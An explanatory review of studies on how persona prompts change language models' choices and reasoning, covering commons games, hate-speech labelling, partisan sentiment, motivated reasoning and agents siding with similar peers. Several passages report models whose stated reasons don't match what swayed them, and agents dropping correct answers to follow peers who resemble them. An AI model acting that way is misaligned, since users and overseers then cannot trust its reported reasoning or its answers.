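Suppose two factories share a river. Each earns 5 if both keep it clean and 2 if both pollute. If only one pollutes, it earns 6 and the other earns nothing. Keeping the river clean isn't an equilibrium, because either factory could raise its earnings from 5 to 6 by polluting. It is an equilibrium for both to pollute, because a factory that cleaned up alone would go from 2 to nothing. This is called a tragedy of the commons, since both would earn more if they kept the river clean.

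Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, built 53 games in which four players each chose between two options. An industrialist could pollute or produce cleanly, a government could regulate or not, an activist could campaign or not, and a citizen could buy cheap or green products. In 41 of the games, the equilibrium was for all four to take the green option. In the other 12, it was for all four to take the opposite option, an outcome they called Tragedy.

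The experiment varied two things independently, in four conditions. The agents received either a description of their role's motives or only the role's name, and they either saw a table of payoffs for all sixteen combinations of choices or had to infer the incentives from a story. The same model played all four roles, choosing for each without seeing the choices made for the others. The models were small, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters.

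Agents with personas almost never reached the equilibrium in the Tragedy games, even when they were shown the payoffs, but they usually reached it in the green games. A persona therefore prevents the payoff-optimal outcome only when that outcome isn't green. The table shows how often each model reached the equilibrium without personas.

| Model, no persona | Tragedy games, payoffs shown | Green games, payoffs hidden | Green games, payoffs shown |
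|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 90% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 98.0% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 97.6% | 93.2% |

Qwen 32B's fall from 96.1% to 16.6% came from showing it the payoffs, not from removing personas, since neither condition included one. When the model had neither a persona nor a payoff table, the story alone was enough to make it cooperate.

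Manoranjan and Gaikwad take the two Qwen models' success in the Tragedy games as a sign that agents without personas follow payoffs, but the results of the green games count against this. In those games the payoff table supports the green outcome, so an agent that followed it should have done better with the table than without it. Qwen 32B did far worse. It may have picked the selfish-looking option whenever it saw a table of numbers, which is correct in a Tragedy game but wrong in a green one. The researchers had also told the agents without personas to act strategically, which models may associate with acting selfishly.

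Manoranjan and Gaikwad report that 88.6% of the equilibria that Qwen 32B reached without personas and with payoffs shown were Tragedies. But the share should be at most 61%, because the model's success rates imply 54 equilibria in the Tragedy games and 34 in the green ones, and by the researchers' definitions a Tragedy can't be an equilibrium in a green game.

A score of zero in the Tragedy games also doesn't necessarily mean that all four agents ignored their payoffs. The Tragedy outcome requires all four, so a single activist who always campaigns prevents it. Still, the experiment shows that a description of motives can outweigh a table of incentives in small models, and that the wording of the description matters. Seven wordings of the same personas led to more than two different outcomes per game on average.

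### When the reasons change and the answer doesn't

Accuracy and choices don't measure what a model writes before it reaches its answer. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) asked three models to label 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech and to list the words that decided each label. The models did this without a persona and then with each of 21 personas, such as a Muslim, a 15-year-old or a left-wing person. The researchers compared the labels and words with those chosen by human annotators.

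Eleven of the personas significantly improved Mistral-Medium's labels, and sixteen significantly worsened Qwen3-32B's. No persona significantly improved any model's choice of words, and several made it worse. A persona can therefore improve a model's labels without improving its reasons for them.

A likely explanation is that the personas changed how strictly the models rated posts. All three models rated posts too harshly, and the best-performing personas did so less. Mistral's labels improved most on posts that attacked no particular group, most of which were normal. With the best persona, its average error on these posts fell from 0.97 to 0.71 steps, where adjacent labels are one step apart, compared with a fall from 0.60 to 0.49 on posts about race or ethnicity. A more lenient persona will score better than an overly strict one on such a test even if it understands the posts no better.

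The written reasoning changed in more obvious ways. One post expressed amazement that white South Africans "still manage to look corporate" in swimming costumes. Annotators had labelled it hate speech. GPT-OSS-120B gave it the same label when playing someone with higher education, but labelled it offensive when playing a left-wing person and normal when playing a right-wing one. Across all the posts, labels differed more among political personas than among almost any other kind. On less sensitive tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive, the labels were mostly the same across personas.

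Giving a model a persona also didn't make it judge like the people the persona described. For example, telling it to be an older Black man didn't reliably bring its answers closer to those of older Black annotators. Yang and colleagues warn that the words a model lists as its reasons may not be the ones that influenced it, so the study measures how good the stated reasons are but can't show what produced the label.

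*Persona Prompting as a Lens* found that answers could improve without the reasons for them improving. *Can We Entrust Justice to AI?* (Lee, Kang and Shin, 2026) added details of gender, race or relationships to murder mysteries with neutral descriptions. Models often labelled a detail irrelevant and then reached a conclusion that it had influenced. Even when the conclusion stayed correct, the reasoning had often changed extensively. The largest model was the most stable, but several small models did better than much larger ones.

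Relationships, especially hostile ones, disrupted the reasoning more than race and gender, which had relatively little effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to ignore demographic identity but not personal relationships. That may be so, but hostility can be relevant to a murder case, since a suspect's hatred of the victim can suggest a motive. And because the researchers put these details into the case, their study is better evidence about distracting information than about a model's own identity. Still, it suggests that hostility may affect a model's reasoning more than a demographic label does, which matters for experiments with rival groups.

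### Is it just obedience?

An obvious objection to much of this work is that the models were following instructions. *Bias Runs Deep* included the instruction "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona." *Persona Prompting as a Lens* instructed the model to think in character and never break it. Wrong answers given under such instructions don't show that a model can't answer correctly, just as an actor who loses on purpose while playing a bad chess player may still be able to play well.

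The reply works well for some of the results. A model playing someone who never went to school should miss questions about organic chemistry, and *Principled Personas* counts this in the model's favour, as fidelity to a relevant trait. The reply also covers most of the results from the strategic games. An activist who campaigns despite a lower payoff is acting on the motives in the prompt, and it's odd to call this a failure of reasoning when the prompt didn't give the payoff table priority over those motives.

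The explanation that the model was just following instructions works badly for the disabled persona. The instruction to mirror a character's abilities explains why performance changed, but a physical disability is no reason to do worse at history or chemistry. Following the instruction would lead to worse answers only if the model associated disability with knowing less. The explanation fails completely for names and colours, because a line such as "Your favorite color is green" gives the model no role to play and no reason to do worse at arithmetic.

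If obedience fully explained the effect, a further instruction should cancel it. Gupta and colleagues told ChatGPT-3.5 not to make stereotypical assumptions, and it made almost no difference. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told their models that irrelevant traits shouldn't affect the quality of an answer. This failed with the smaller models but reduced the effect of names and colours in the two largest, which had 70 and 72 billion parameters. More capable models may be better at distinguishing what a role requires from irrelevant details in the prompt.

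A role can reasonably determine what an agent wants, how it talks and what it is supposed to know, but it can't change facts such as the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice.

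## Attitudes toward out-groups and reasoning toward the group's conclusion

Language models write more warmly about "us" than about "them" even without a persona, and a partisan persona can widen the gap. This difference in attitude doesn't show that the model interprets evidence in its group's favour, which is harder to test.

### Completing "We are" and "They are"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues collected 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are" from each of 77 models. A separate model classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. For example, a sentence from GPT-2 described "us" as "a group of talented young people", and one from another model described "them" with an obscenity.

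For 56 of the models, the prompt was only "We are" or "They are". The researchers compared odds, meaning the probability that a sentence is positive divided by the probability that it isn't. The odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". The paper's wording, "93% more likely", makes the effect sound larger than it is. If 30% of the "They are" sentences were positive, 93% higher odds would mean that 45% of the "We are" sentences were positive, which is 50% more.

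Of the 56 models, 52 favoured "us" and 50 disparaged "them". Human-written sentences from web text of the kind used in pre-training showed the same pattern, with odds 68% higher for positive sentences about "us" and 70% higher for negative sentences about "them". Chat training generally weakened the bias without removing it. In logs of real conversations with chatbots, the models' odds were 80% higher for positive sentences about "us" and 57% higher for negative sentences about "them". The users' odds were 158% higher for negative sentences about "them". *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in Chinese, where chat-style training often narrowed the gap in sentiment but had less effect on the gap in toxic language.

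Hu and colleagues also showed that training text can cause the bias. They fine-tuned three families of older models on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. The odds of a sentence being positive were 86% higher for sentences about "us" than for sentences about "them" before fine-tuning, and 361% higher afterwards. The odds of a sentence being negative were 83% higher for sentences about "them" before fine-tuning, and 550% higher afterwards. When they repeated the fine-tuning on a small GPT-2 model after deleting the tweets' positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them", both biases ended up close to their original levels or lower.

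The bias may be hard to remove from a trained model. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) traced it to a sparse set of connections in GPT-2 and Llama models. Disrupting those connections reduced the bias more than disrupting random ones, but it also substantially damaged the models' general language ability.

A model can show these biases without belonging to a group. People who write "We are" on the web are often describing their own company or club, and few describe it unfavourably. Sentences that begin "They are" may not be about rivals. In a later study, for example, GPT-4o wrote "They are growing tomatoes in their backyard". A model that predicts such text well will favour "us" whoever "we" are. Persona experiments therefore need to show a change from this baseline.

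### Personas with opposing values

Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024), in *I Am Not Them*, gave models personas defined by their values. In English, French and German, the persona was "a person attributing extremely more importance to Individualism". In Chinese, Japanese and Korean, it favoured collectivism. The models rated their agreement, from 1 to 9, with eight individualist statements, such as "One should live one's life independently of others", and nine collectivist ones. They rated each statement 100 times with the persona and 100 times without it.

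Adopting the persona raised ChatGPT's agreement with the persona's own values by 1.15 points on average and lowered its agreement with the opposing values by 3.96. The fall was 3.45 times as large as the rise, compared with 5.18 times for Gemini and 1.84 times for Llama 2. Dong and colleagues conclude that rejection of the out-group's values is stronger than support for the in-group's, and they connect this to prejudice and social division.

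Much of the difference comes from the scale, however, because ChatGPT already agreed with both sets of statements without a persona. In English it averaged 7.00 for individualism and 7.37 for collectivism, so its agreement with individualism could rise by only 2 points, while its agreement with collectivism could fall by more than 6. Relative to the room available, the personas increased support for their own values more than they reduced support for the opposing ones. Across the six languages, they moved ChatGPT 74% of the way to the top of the scale on their own values and 61% of the way to the bottom on the opposing ones.

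A second paper from the same group, *Persona Setting Pitfall* (Dong, Chin and colleagues, 2024), has a similar problem. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate its agreement with six Republican and six Democratic statements, such as one on whether possessing marijuana for personal use should be legal, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). They again collected 100 answers per statement. The table's last column gives each change as a share of the largest change the scale allowed.

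| Persona | Statements | Without persona | With persona | Share of possible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Republican | −1.53 | 0.90 | 54% |
| Republican | Democratic | 2.43 | −0.54 | 55% |
| Democrat | Democratic | 2.43 | 2.84 | 72% |
| Democrat | Republican | −1.53 | −2.54 | 69% |

By this measure, support and rejection were almost equal for both personas. The paper itself reports Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. For the Republican persona, d was 2.12 for rejection and 1.31 for support. For the Democrat persona, it was 0.80 for rejection and 0.84 for support. So rejection was at least about as strong as support, but the evidence that it was generally stronger is weak.

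The prompts also included both a party's name and a description of its beliefs. The Republican one began, "You are a Republican and believe that the government should provide fewer services". A model that then disagrees with Democratic statements about regulation is roughly following the prompt. When the researchers used only the name or only the description, the pattern remained but was much weaker. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that personas move models' political answers in predictable directions.

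The gender prompts were much less detailed, just "Suppose you are a man" or "Suppose you are a woman". GPT-4o rated its agreement with ten sexist statements, five about each sex. As a man, it disagreed more strongly with the statements about men (−1.80, compared with −1.06 without a persona) and less strongly with those about women (−2.08, compared with −2.58). As a woman, it disagreed less strongly with the statements about men (−0.54), as social identity theory would predict. But it also disagreed slightly less with the statements about women (−2.43), which is the opposite of favouring its own group. All these averages are negative, so the "hostility" the paper describes is only milder disagreement with sexist statements.

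*Persona Setting Pitfall* recommends assigning a disfavoured identity to reduce bias, because the Republican persona cut the gap between GPT-4o's scores for the two sets of political statements from 3.96 to 1.44. But with that persona, the model now leaned toward the Republican statements. This seems a questionable way to make a model impartial, and the scores don't show that it would judge arguments from either party more fairly.

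### Conservative and liberal sentences

In *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) told five models to consider themselves a conservative or a liberal "in U.S political perspective" and to write sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". GPT-4.1 scored each sentence from 0 (no bias) to 100 (strong favouritism or hostility). The table shows the average hostility of the "They are" sentences for four of the models.

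| Model | No persona | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.2 | 68.6 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 76.8 |
| Grok 3 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 63.6 | 91.4 | 94.7 |

Both personas increased hostility in every case, the conservative one more than the liberal one. Models with the liberal persona usually wrote about "us" at least as favourably as those with the conservative persona. Llama's sentences about "us" had an average favourability score of 92.2 with the liberal persona and 76.3 with the conservative one. Telling the models to write about the opposing side by name raised hostility by a further 9.1% with the liberal persona and 7.7% with the conservative one.

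Some of the increase over the first column probably comes from a change of subject. Only the persona prompts mention American politics, and sentences about politics are angrier than sentences about everyday subjects. A prompt asking for sentences about politics without assigning the model a side would have shown how much of the increase came from the persona.

The difference between the liberal and conservative personas depends heavily on the judge. When people scored 500 of the sentences, GPT-4.1's scores differed from theirs by 12.6 points on average, more than the gap between the two personas in three of the four rows. Averaging over many sentences reduces random errors, but it wouldn't remove any tendency to judge conservative language more harshly. Prama and colleagues chose GPT-4.1, which was also one of the models they were testing, because its scores came closest to the human ones,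 and they acknowledge that it may introduce its own bias.

They also tested OLMoE, a small open model, and found far less bias. Its hostility score was 12.7 without a persona, 20.1 as a liberal and 22.1 as a conservative. They attribute this to training data that excluded social media, but the model's small size could also explain it. The experiment by Hu and colleagues is better evidence that training data matter, because it changed the tweets and kept the model the same.

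Prama and colleagues suggest that models learn "cognitive styles" along with attitudes, and draw on them when they take on a persona. Cognitive style would include how someone treats an argument from the other side, but their experiment didn't include any arguments, so it can't support this suggestion.

### Why disagreement isn't the same as discounting

Two agents can disagree strongly and still weigh evidence in the same way. Suppose that an agent with a Democratic persona gives an 80% probability to the claim that a job-training scheme raises employment, and an agent with a Republican persona gives it 20%. Both read a trial whose result is four times as likely if the scheme works as if it doesn't. Bayes' rule multiplies each agent's odds by 4:

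Democrat: 0.8/0.2 × 4 = 16, or 94%

Republican: 0.2/0.8 × 4 = 1, or 50%

A survey taken afterwards would show the two agents 44 points apart, even though they gave the trial the same weight. If the Republican agent had multiplied its odds by only 2, it would have reached only 33% and would have been discounting the evidence. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to measure each agent before and after it sees the evidence, or change the source of the evidence while keeping its content the same.

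The studies of Hu, Dong and Prama did neither. Many of their statements also concern questions of value that no trial could settle, such as whether a mother's first duty is to her home. A persona's attitudes might still predict how it handles evidence, since a model that has learned to write like an angry partisan may also have learned to argue like one. But this has to be tested separately.

### Four studies of motivated reasoning, repeated on models

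Motivated reasoning, or weighing evidence so as to reach a wanted conclusion, is more relevant than out-group attitudes to whether a persona changes a model's reasoning. Pate and colleagues repeated four political experiments, originally run with 8,558 people, on ten models from five companies. They use "base" to mean ordinary chat models without a persona. In each prompt, they gave the model the information, arguments and motivational cues that one group of participants had received, and asked for numerical answers.

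The smallest group in any of the human experiments had 44 people, so the researchers collected at least 44 answers for each of the 73 conditions and scaled the larger groups down in proportion. A full set took 3,574 generations. They then checked whether the conditions that raised or lowered support among people did the same for the model.

They measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings by looking at every pair of conditions. Leaving aside a correction for ties,

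τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs.

Suppose people's average support for a policy is 3 in condition A, 4 in B and 5 in C, while a model's is 4, 6 and 5. Both sets of averages put A below B and C, but they rank B and C in opposite orders. Two of the three pairs match and one is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship and −1 means opposite rankings.

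| Topic of the human study | What pushed people toward a side | Models with enough answers | Range of tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 energy law | Expecting to justify their party affiliation | 7 | −0.03 to 0.53 |
| Fracking and carbon nanotubes | Politicised accounts of the science | 4 | −0.02 to 0.50 |
| Oil drilling and the DREAM Act on immigration | Hearing that the parties were polarised | 4 | −0.26 to 0.31 |
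| Tax cuts and a student bill | Polarised parties, and a personal stake | 7 | −0.02 to 0.22 |

No model's answers correlated strongly with people's in any of the studies. Only three of the 22 correlations were statistically significant. The highest was GPT-4o mini's moderate correlation of 0.53 for the energy law, which is equivalent to ranking about three quarters of the pairs in the same order as people did.

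Pate and colleagues conclude that models without personas don't reproduce human motivated reasoning. This seems right, but tau measures motivation only indirectly. The conditions also differed in other ways, such as how strong the arguments were, so a model could get a low tau because it responded to different arguments than people did. People's averages are also noisy, so even a second sample of people wouldn't match the first perfectly. In the study of fracking and nanotubes, the models supported the technologies almost unanimously whatever they read, which left little variation to correlate.

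#### Missing answers

Testing ten models in four studies would have given 40 correlations, but only 22 are available because the researchers dropped a model from a study when it failed to give more than 10% of the expected answers in any condition. Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't qualify for any study. Only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B qualified for all four, so the results describe small models that are willing to state political opinions.

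In the energy study, Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer only when the prompt told it to expect to justify its party affiliation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed mostly when the prompt contained no motivational cue. So a cue could change whether a model gave an opinion, even though the cues hardly shifted models' opinions in the direction they shift people's.

Pate and colleagues describe this as opting out, and some models objected that an AI has no opinions on such matters. But some of the reasoning models may have run out of tokens before they could answer. Reasoning models account for 11 of the 18 missing results, and their reasoning and answer together were limited to 2,000 tokens, a limit set after early tests in which they often failed to answer within 1,000. When the researchers asked five of the other models to explain their answers, far fewer answers were missing,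 but the correlations with people's answers remained weak or negative.

#### Ratings of the arguments

In two of the studies, participants also rated the strength of the arguments for and against a policy. These ratings come closer to measuring how participants weigh evidence, since a motivated reasoner should find the same argument stronger when it supports their side. In the study of tax cuts and the student bill, the arguments for each policy stayed the same while the cues around them changed. Most of the models still rated those arguments quite differently across conditions, though some of this variation may be noise. The variation was almost unrelated to the human pattern, with tau between −0.08 and 0.18.

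The models' opinions also matched their own ratings of the arguments less closely than people's did. Across that study's conditions, tau between opinions and ratings was 0.90 for people and between 0.19 and 0.66 for the models. Asking the models for an explanation usually raised the figure. Pate and colleagues treat the models' lower agreement as a weakness, but close agreement isn't always a sign of good reasoning. Someone who supports a tax cut out of party loyalty, and then rates every argument for it as strong, will also have opinions that match their ratings.

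### A cue without a side

The cue in the energy study worked on people by reminding them of their existing party allegiance. The models received the same cue but had no assigned party affiliation to justify. A directional cue alone may not influence a model that hasn't been assigned a side.

Studies that did assign a side seem to fit this explanation. Pate and colleagues report that earlier work by Dash and others and by Cho and others found biases resembling motivated reasoning in models given traits such as a political affiliation or an occupation. Pate and colleagues suggest that any motivation a model shows may depend heavily on its persona.

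Pate and colleagues complicate this in an appendix, where they repeated the study of fracking and carbon nanotubes with personas that matched the original participants in age, sex, race, education, income, ideology, party and strength of party feeling. The personas changed the models' answers, but every tau was still below 0.24 and none was significant. They take this as a sign that motivational cues don't affect models the way they affect people, even when the models have personas.

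This was a poor test of party loyalty, though. The personas belonged to parties, but none of the study's twelve conditions included their party's position on fracking or nanotubes. Instead, a text that cast doubt on the science pushed them toward a conclusion, and a Democrat and a Republican could have equal reason to accept or reject that text. The researchers chose this study because its authors had published the participants' demographic details in a usable form. They didn't repeat the energy study, which included party endorsements.

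A better experiment would give the same model a Democratic persona in some runs and a Republican one in others. Both personas would read the same arguments about the energy law. Some prompts would include one party's endorsement, and half would say that the reader must later justify their party affiliation. If the personas rated the arguments differently only when the prompt named the endorsing party, that would be evidence that partisanship affected how the model weighed them. If the instruction to justify their affiliation then widened the difference, the model would be responding much as people did to a cue to reason toward their party's position.

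## Whether agents believe peers who resemble them over peers who are right

It is easier to show that an agent has weighed a source unfairly with exam questions than with political questions, which often have no agreed answer. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei and colleagues gave an agent a persona and a question, then showed it conflicting answers from two peers, only one of whom had a persona resembling the agent's own.

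In one sample prompt, the agent plays a 35-year-old software engineer who values logical reasoning. A 34-year-old data scientist says the capital of France is London, while a 28-year-old artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis says it is Paris. The agent must reply with only an answer.

### How the test works

The researchers created the peers by having a language model write six variations on each agent's persona, from "completely unrelated" (similarity 0) to "almost same" (similarity 1) in steps of 0.2. The three most similar formed the in-group and the other three the out-group. The distance between an in-group peer and an out-group peer is the difference between their similarity scores. This distance ranged from 0.2 to 1.

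The study covered GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B on seven sets of questions. The agent first answered alone. It then saw both peers' answers in random order and chose between the right answer and two wrong ones. Lei and colleagues defined two truth deviation rates and called the difference between them the tribe coefficient:

TDR-I = P(agent gives the in-group peer's answer | that answer is wrong)

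TDR-O = P(agent gives the out-group peer's answer | that answer is wrong)

TC = TDR-I − TDR-O

Suppose that both peers are wrong in 100 trials, each with a different wrong answer. The agent answers correctly 60 times, follows the similar peer 28 times and follows the dissimilar one 12 times. Its tribe coefficient is the difference between 28% and 12%, or 16 points. An agent that followed each peer 45 times would be misled 90 times instead of 40, but its coefficient would be zero, because the coefficient measures only how much the agent favours the similar peer.

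### Two wrong answers

In the first test, both peers were wrong, so the agent had no good reason to prefer either answer. For the six question sets with detailed figures, the table shows the tribe coefficient, in percentage points, at the smallest and largest distances between the peers.

| Questions | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 6.5 → 15.3 | 4.2 → 27.0 | 7.7 → 48.5 |
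| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 1.4 → 12.9 | 2.8 → 24.1 | 4.3 → 24.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.3 → 43.5 | 0.0 → 39.1 | 17.4 → 47.8 |
| HLE (very hard questions) | 25.4 → 48.3 | −12.7 → 39.7 | 17.5 → 31.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 4.3 → 20.8 | 1.0 → 20.3 | 0.0 → 35.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.2 → 10.0 | −2.4 → 21.1 | −1.2 → 27.8 |

The coefficient was higher at the largest distance in all 18 cases, which is good evidence that the personas influenced the answers. It rose at every step in only four of the 18, although Lei and colleagues report a steady rise with distance. Much of the unevenness is probably noise, since the GPQA figures at each extreme appear to come from just 23 trials.

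The agent had three answers to choose from, so its accuracy and tribe coefficient roughly determine how often it followed each peer. At the largest distance on MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o was right 52.8% of the time, followed the similar peer about 34% of the time and the dissimilar one about 13%.

The researchers say they counted only agents that had answered correctly on their own, but their figures don't fit this. In their second test, described below, GPT-4o gave a similar peer's wrong answer to GPQA questions 67.7% of the time, while its error rate rose by only 31.3 points. If all the agents had started out right, the error rate would have risen by at least 67.7 points, so many must have been wrong already. An agent that doesn't know the answer may be using resemblance as a tiebreaker, which is less alarming than giving up a correct answer to side with its group.

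### One peer at a time

In the second test, the agent saw a wrong answer from a single peer, whose persona was either similar or dissimilar to its own. The agent adopted the wrong answer more often from the similar peer in every case, but the difference averaged only 5 percentage points and ranged from 2.0 to 11.6. On MMLU-Pro questions, Qwen3-8B adopted the wrong answer 75.5% of the time from similar peers and 72.6% of the time from dissimilar ones.

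These agents accepted out-group information nearly as readily as in-group information when they heard from only one peer. Resemblance mattered much more when they had to choose between two. With both peers present, Qwen's tribe coefficient on MMLU-Pro averaged roughly 15 points. Some of this increase is arithmetic, because an agent that switches from the dissimilar peer's answer to the similar one's lowers the acceptance rate for one and raises it for the other. But that could at most double the 2.9-point gap seen with one peer.

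The third test hid the peers' personas and labelled the peers "Anonymous Agent 1" and "Anonymous Agent 2". The tribe coefficient fell close to zero, and Lei and colleagues conclude that identity cues cause the bias. The result does show that something in the descriptions matters, but it was almost inevitable, because an agent can't favour a similar peer if it doesn't know which peer is similar.

Hiding the descriptions also removes any other reason the model might have to prefer one peer. The data scientist in the sample prompt resembles the software engineer but also sounds better at answering exam questions than an artist who distrusts analysis. A near-copy of a persona also repeats many of its words, which might lead a model to favor that peer without any sense of a shared group. A more informative control would keep the peers' descriptions and remove the agent's own. If a model with no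 persona still preferred the data scientist, resemblance wouldn't explain the preference.

### When one peer is right

The fourth test compares accuracy when both peers are wrong with accuracy when one of them is right. The table shows the MMLU-Pro results.

| Model | Distance | Both wrong | Dissimilar peer right | Similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 60.5% | 71.9% | 72.9% |
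| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2 | 71.0% | 71.9% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2 | 29.5% | 65.2% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

When the two peers differed most in their similarity to the agent, GPT-4o gained 34.2 points if the similar peer switched from a wrong answer to the right one, but only 5.2 points if the dissimilar peer did. This is the study's best evidence that agents discount correct answers from dissimilar peers. When the two peers were almost equally similar to the agent, GPT-4o gained about as much from either.

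Lei and colleagues say that GPT-4o and DeepSeek largely ignored correct answers from dissimilar peers. When the correct answer came from the least similar kind of peer, DeepSeek's accuracy didn't improve at all, but Qwen's rose by 21.7 points.

On BBQ, a correct dissimilar peer made GPT-4o less accurate. At the largest distance, its accuracy was 85.5% when both peers were wrong and 79.5% when the dissimilar one was right. GPT-4o may have moved away from an answer because of who gave it. But at the two smallest distances, a correct answer from the similar peer also lowered its accuracy slightly, so the peer's dissimilarity can't be the whole explanation.

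### Harder questions and possible remedies

Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, GPT-4o's tribe coefficient tended to be higher in subjects where the model was less accurate on its own (correlation −0.704). Lei and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut in which the agent relies on identity when a question is too hard to reason through.

Part of the correlation comes from the measure itself, though. An agent that knows the answer and sticks to it follows neither peer, so favouritism can rarely show on easy subjects. Comparing only the errors is fairer. At the largest distance, about 94% of GPT-4o's errors on BBQ, its easiest set, matched the similar peer's answer, compared with about 76% on HLE, its hardest. By this measure, difficulty gave similar peers more chances to influence the answer but didn't make the model more partial to them.

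The favouritism persisted in several variations on the test, including when the researchers raised or lowered the randomness of GPT-4o's output. In groups of four peers, wrong answers from similar peers misled GPT-4o more than wrong answers from dissimilar ones, even when three of the four were dissimilar.

Lei and colleagues tried three remedies with GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro:

- An identity-blind instruction told the agent to judge each answer by its factual correctness, "not on who said it".
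- Structured counterfactual reasoning had the agent write down why each peer might be wrong, then why each might be right, before it decided.
- A third method had the agent imagine what a neutral logician and then a sceptic would say about the two answers.

All three substantially reduced the tribe coefficient. The instruction worked best and used the least compute, since the agent still replied with only an answer. But a lower coefficient doesn't necessarily mean better answers, because an agent that follows both peers into error equally often also scores zero. The instruction's success doesn't show why the agent favoured similar peers either. The agent may have mistakenly believed that they were more accurate, or it may have been playing a role that it thought required loyalty. Telling it that resemblance is no guide to accuracy could reduce the preference in either case.

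### Shared gender and race

Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, used simpler personas, such as "woman" or "Black", so agents resembled each other if they shared a gender or a race. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 on two tasks. In one, two agents began with opposite answers to a GPQA question, each with written reasoning, and then reconsidered. In the other, one agent tried to change another's mind about an issue, such as whether police officers should have to wear body cameras.

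On the science questions, the researchers swapped the right and wrong starting answers between the personas, so no persona was right more often than another. The table shows how many percentage points more often agents adopted the view of a partner who shared their persona than that of the average partner.

| Task | Model | Same gender | Same race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | GPT-4o | +0.4 | +1.9 |
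| Science questions | Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.2 | −2.5 |
| Science questions | DeepSeek-V3 | +2.2 | +5.7 |
| Persuasion | GPT-4o | +3.7 | +5.8 |
| Persuasion | Gemini 1.5 Pro | +5.3 | +12.3 |
| Persuasion | DeepSeek-V3 | +7.5 | +3.3 |

Every persona appears equally often as speaker and listener in these averages, so general distrust of one group shouldn't produce the gaps. Agents seem to favour partners who share their persona, but the effect was small on questions with a right answer. General conformity was much stronger. Even without personas, a GPT-4o agent that began with the right answer gave it up 76.3% of the time.

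The gaps may be larger in the persuasion task because views on the police have more to do with identity than physics does. The instructions may also matter, since the science task required agents to explain their answers step by step, while the persuasion task in these one-round tests told the listener to state a position without justifying it. Soffer and colleagues, who used arbitrary group labels instead of personas, found that written-out reasoning removed most of the effect of group membership on conformity.

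A source's identity also mattered when the listener had no persona. In the persuasion task, a White persona persuaded a default GPT-4o agent 66.4% of the time, compared with 76.3% to 78.7% for personas of the other three races. The White persona was the least persuasive of the four for every model on both tasks. Li and colleagues report a similar distrust of men, but men were the least persuasive of five gender personas in only four of the six combinations of model and task, and were the most persuasive in one.

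This kind of distrust can make a group less accurate. In one setup, two GPT-4o agents discussed a science question for up to five rounds. When they agreed on an answer, it was right 66.7% of the time if the agent with the Black persona had started with the right answer, and 57.7% if the agent with the White persona had. The gap was 17 points for Gemini and 15 for DeepSeek. But it reversed in groups of four or six Gemini agents, which did better when the agents with White personas started out right.

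Agents don't always prefer sources like themselves. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that models tended to choose peers whose beliefs were slightly further from their own than human participants did. Lei and Li tested models much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, so their results may not describe current agents.

### When it is rational to trust a similar peer

Lei and colleagues describe their results as tribal loyalty overriding accuracy. But an agent might follow a similar peer because it expects that peer to be right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, T and F, and an agent is 60% sure of T. The in-group peer says F and the out-group peer says T. If the peers make their mistakes independently, Bayes' rule multiplies the agent's odds on T by one ratio for each peer. If the agent thinks both peers are right 70% of the time, the ratios cancel out:

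0.6/0.4 × 0.7/0.3 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.5, or 60%.

If it thinks the in-group peer is right 80% of the time, the result is

0.6/0.4 × 0.7/0.3 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.875, or about 47%.

The agent should now switch to F, even if T is correct. The threshold for switching is about 78%, so believing that similar peers are right eight points more often would be enough.

By contrast, an agent that was 90% sure of T should switch only if it thought the in-group peer was right more than 95% of the time. A rational agent that trusted similar peers slightly more would therefore show favouritism mainly on hard questions. Lei and colleagues found this correlation with difficulty, but it could result from either a crude shortcut or sensible use of a belief about who is reliable.

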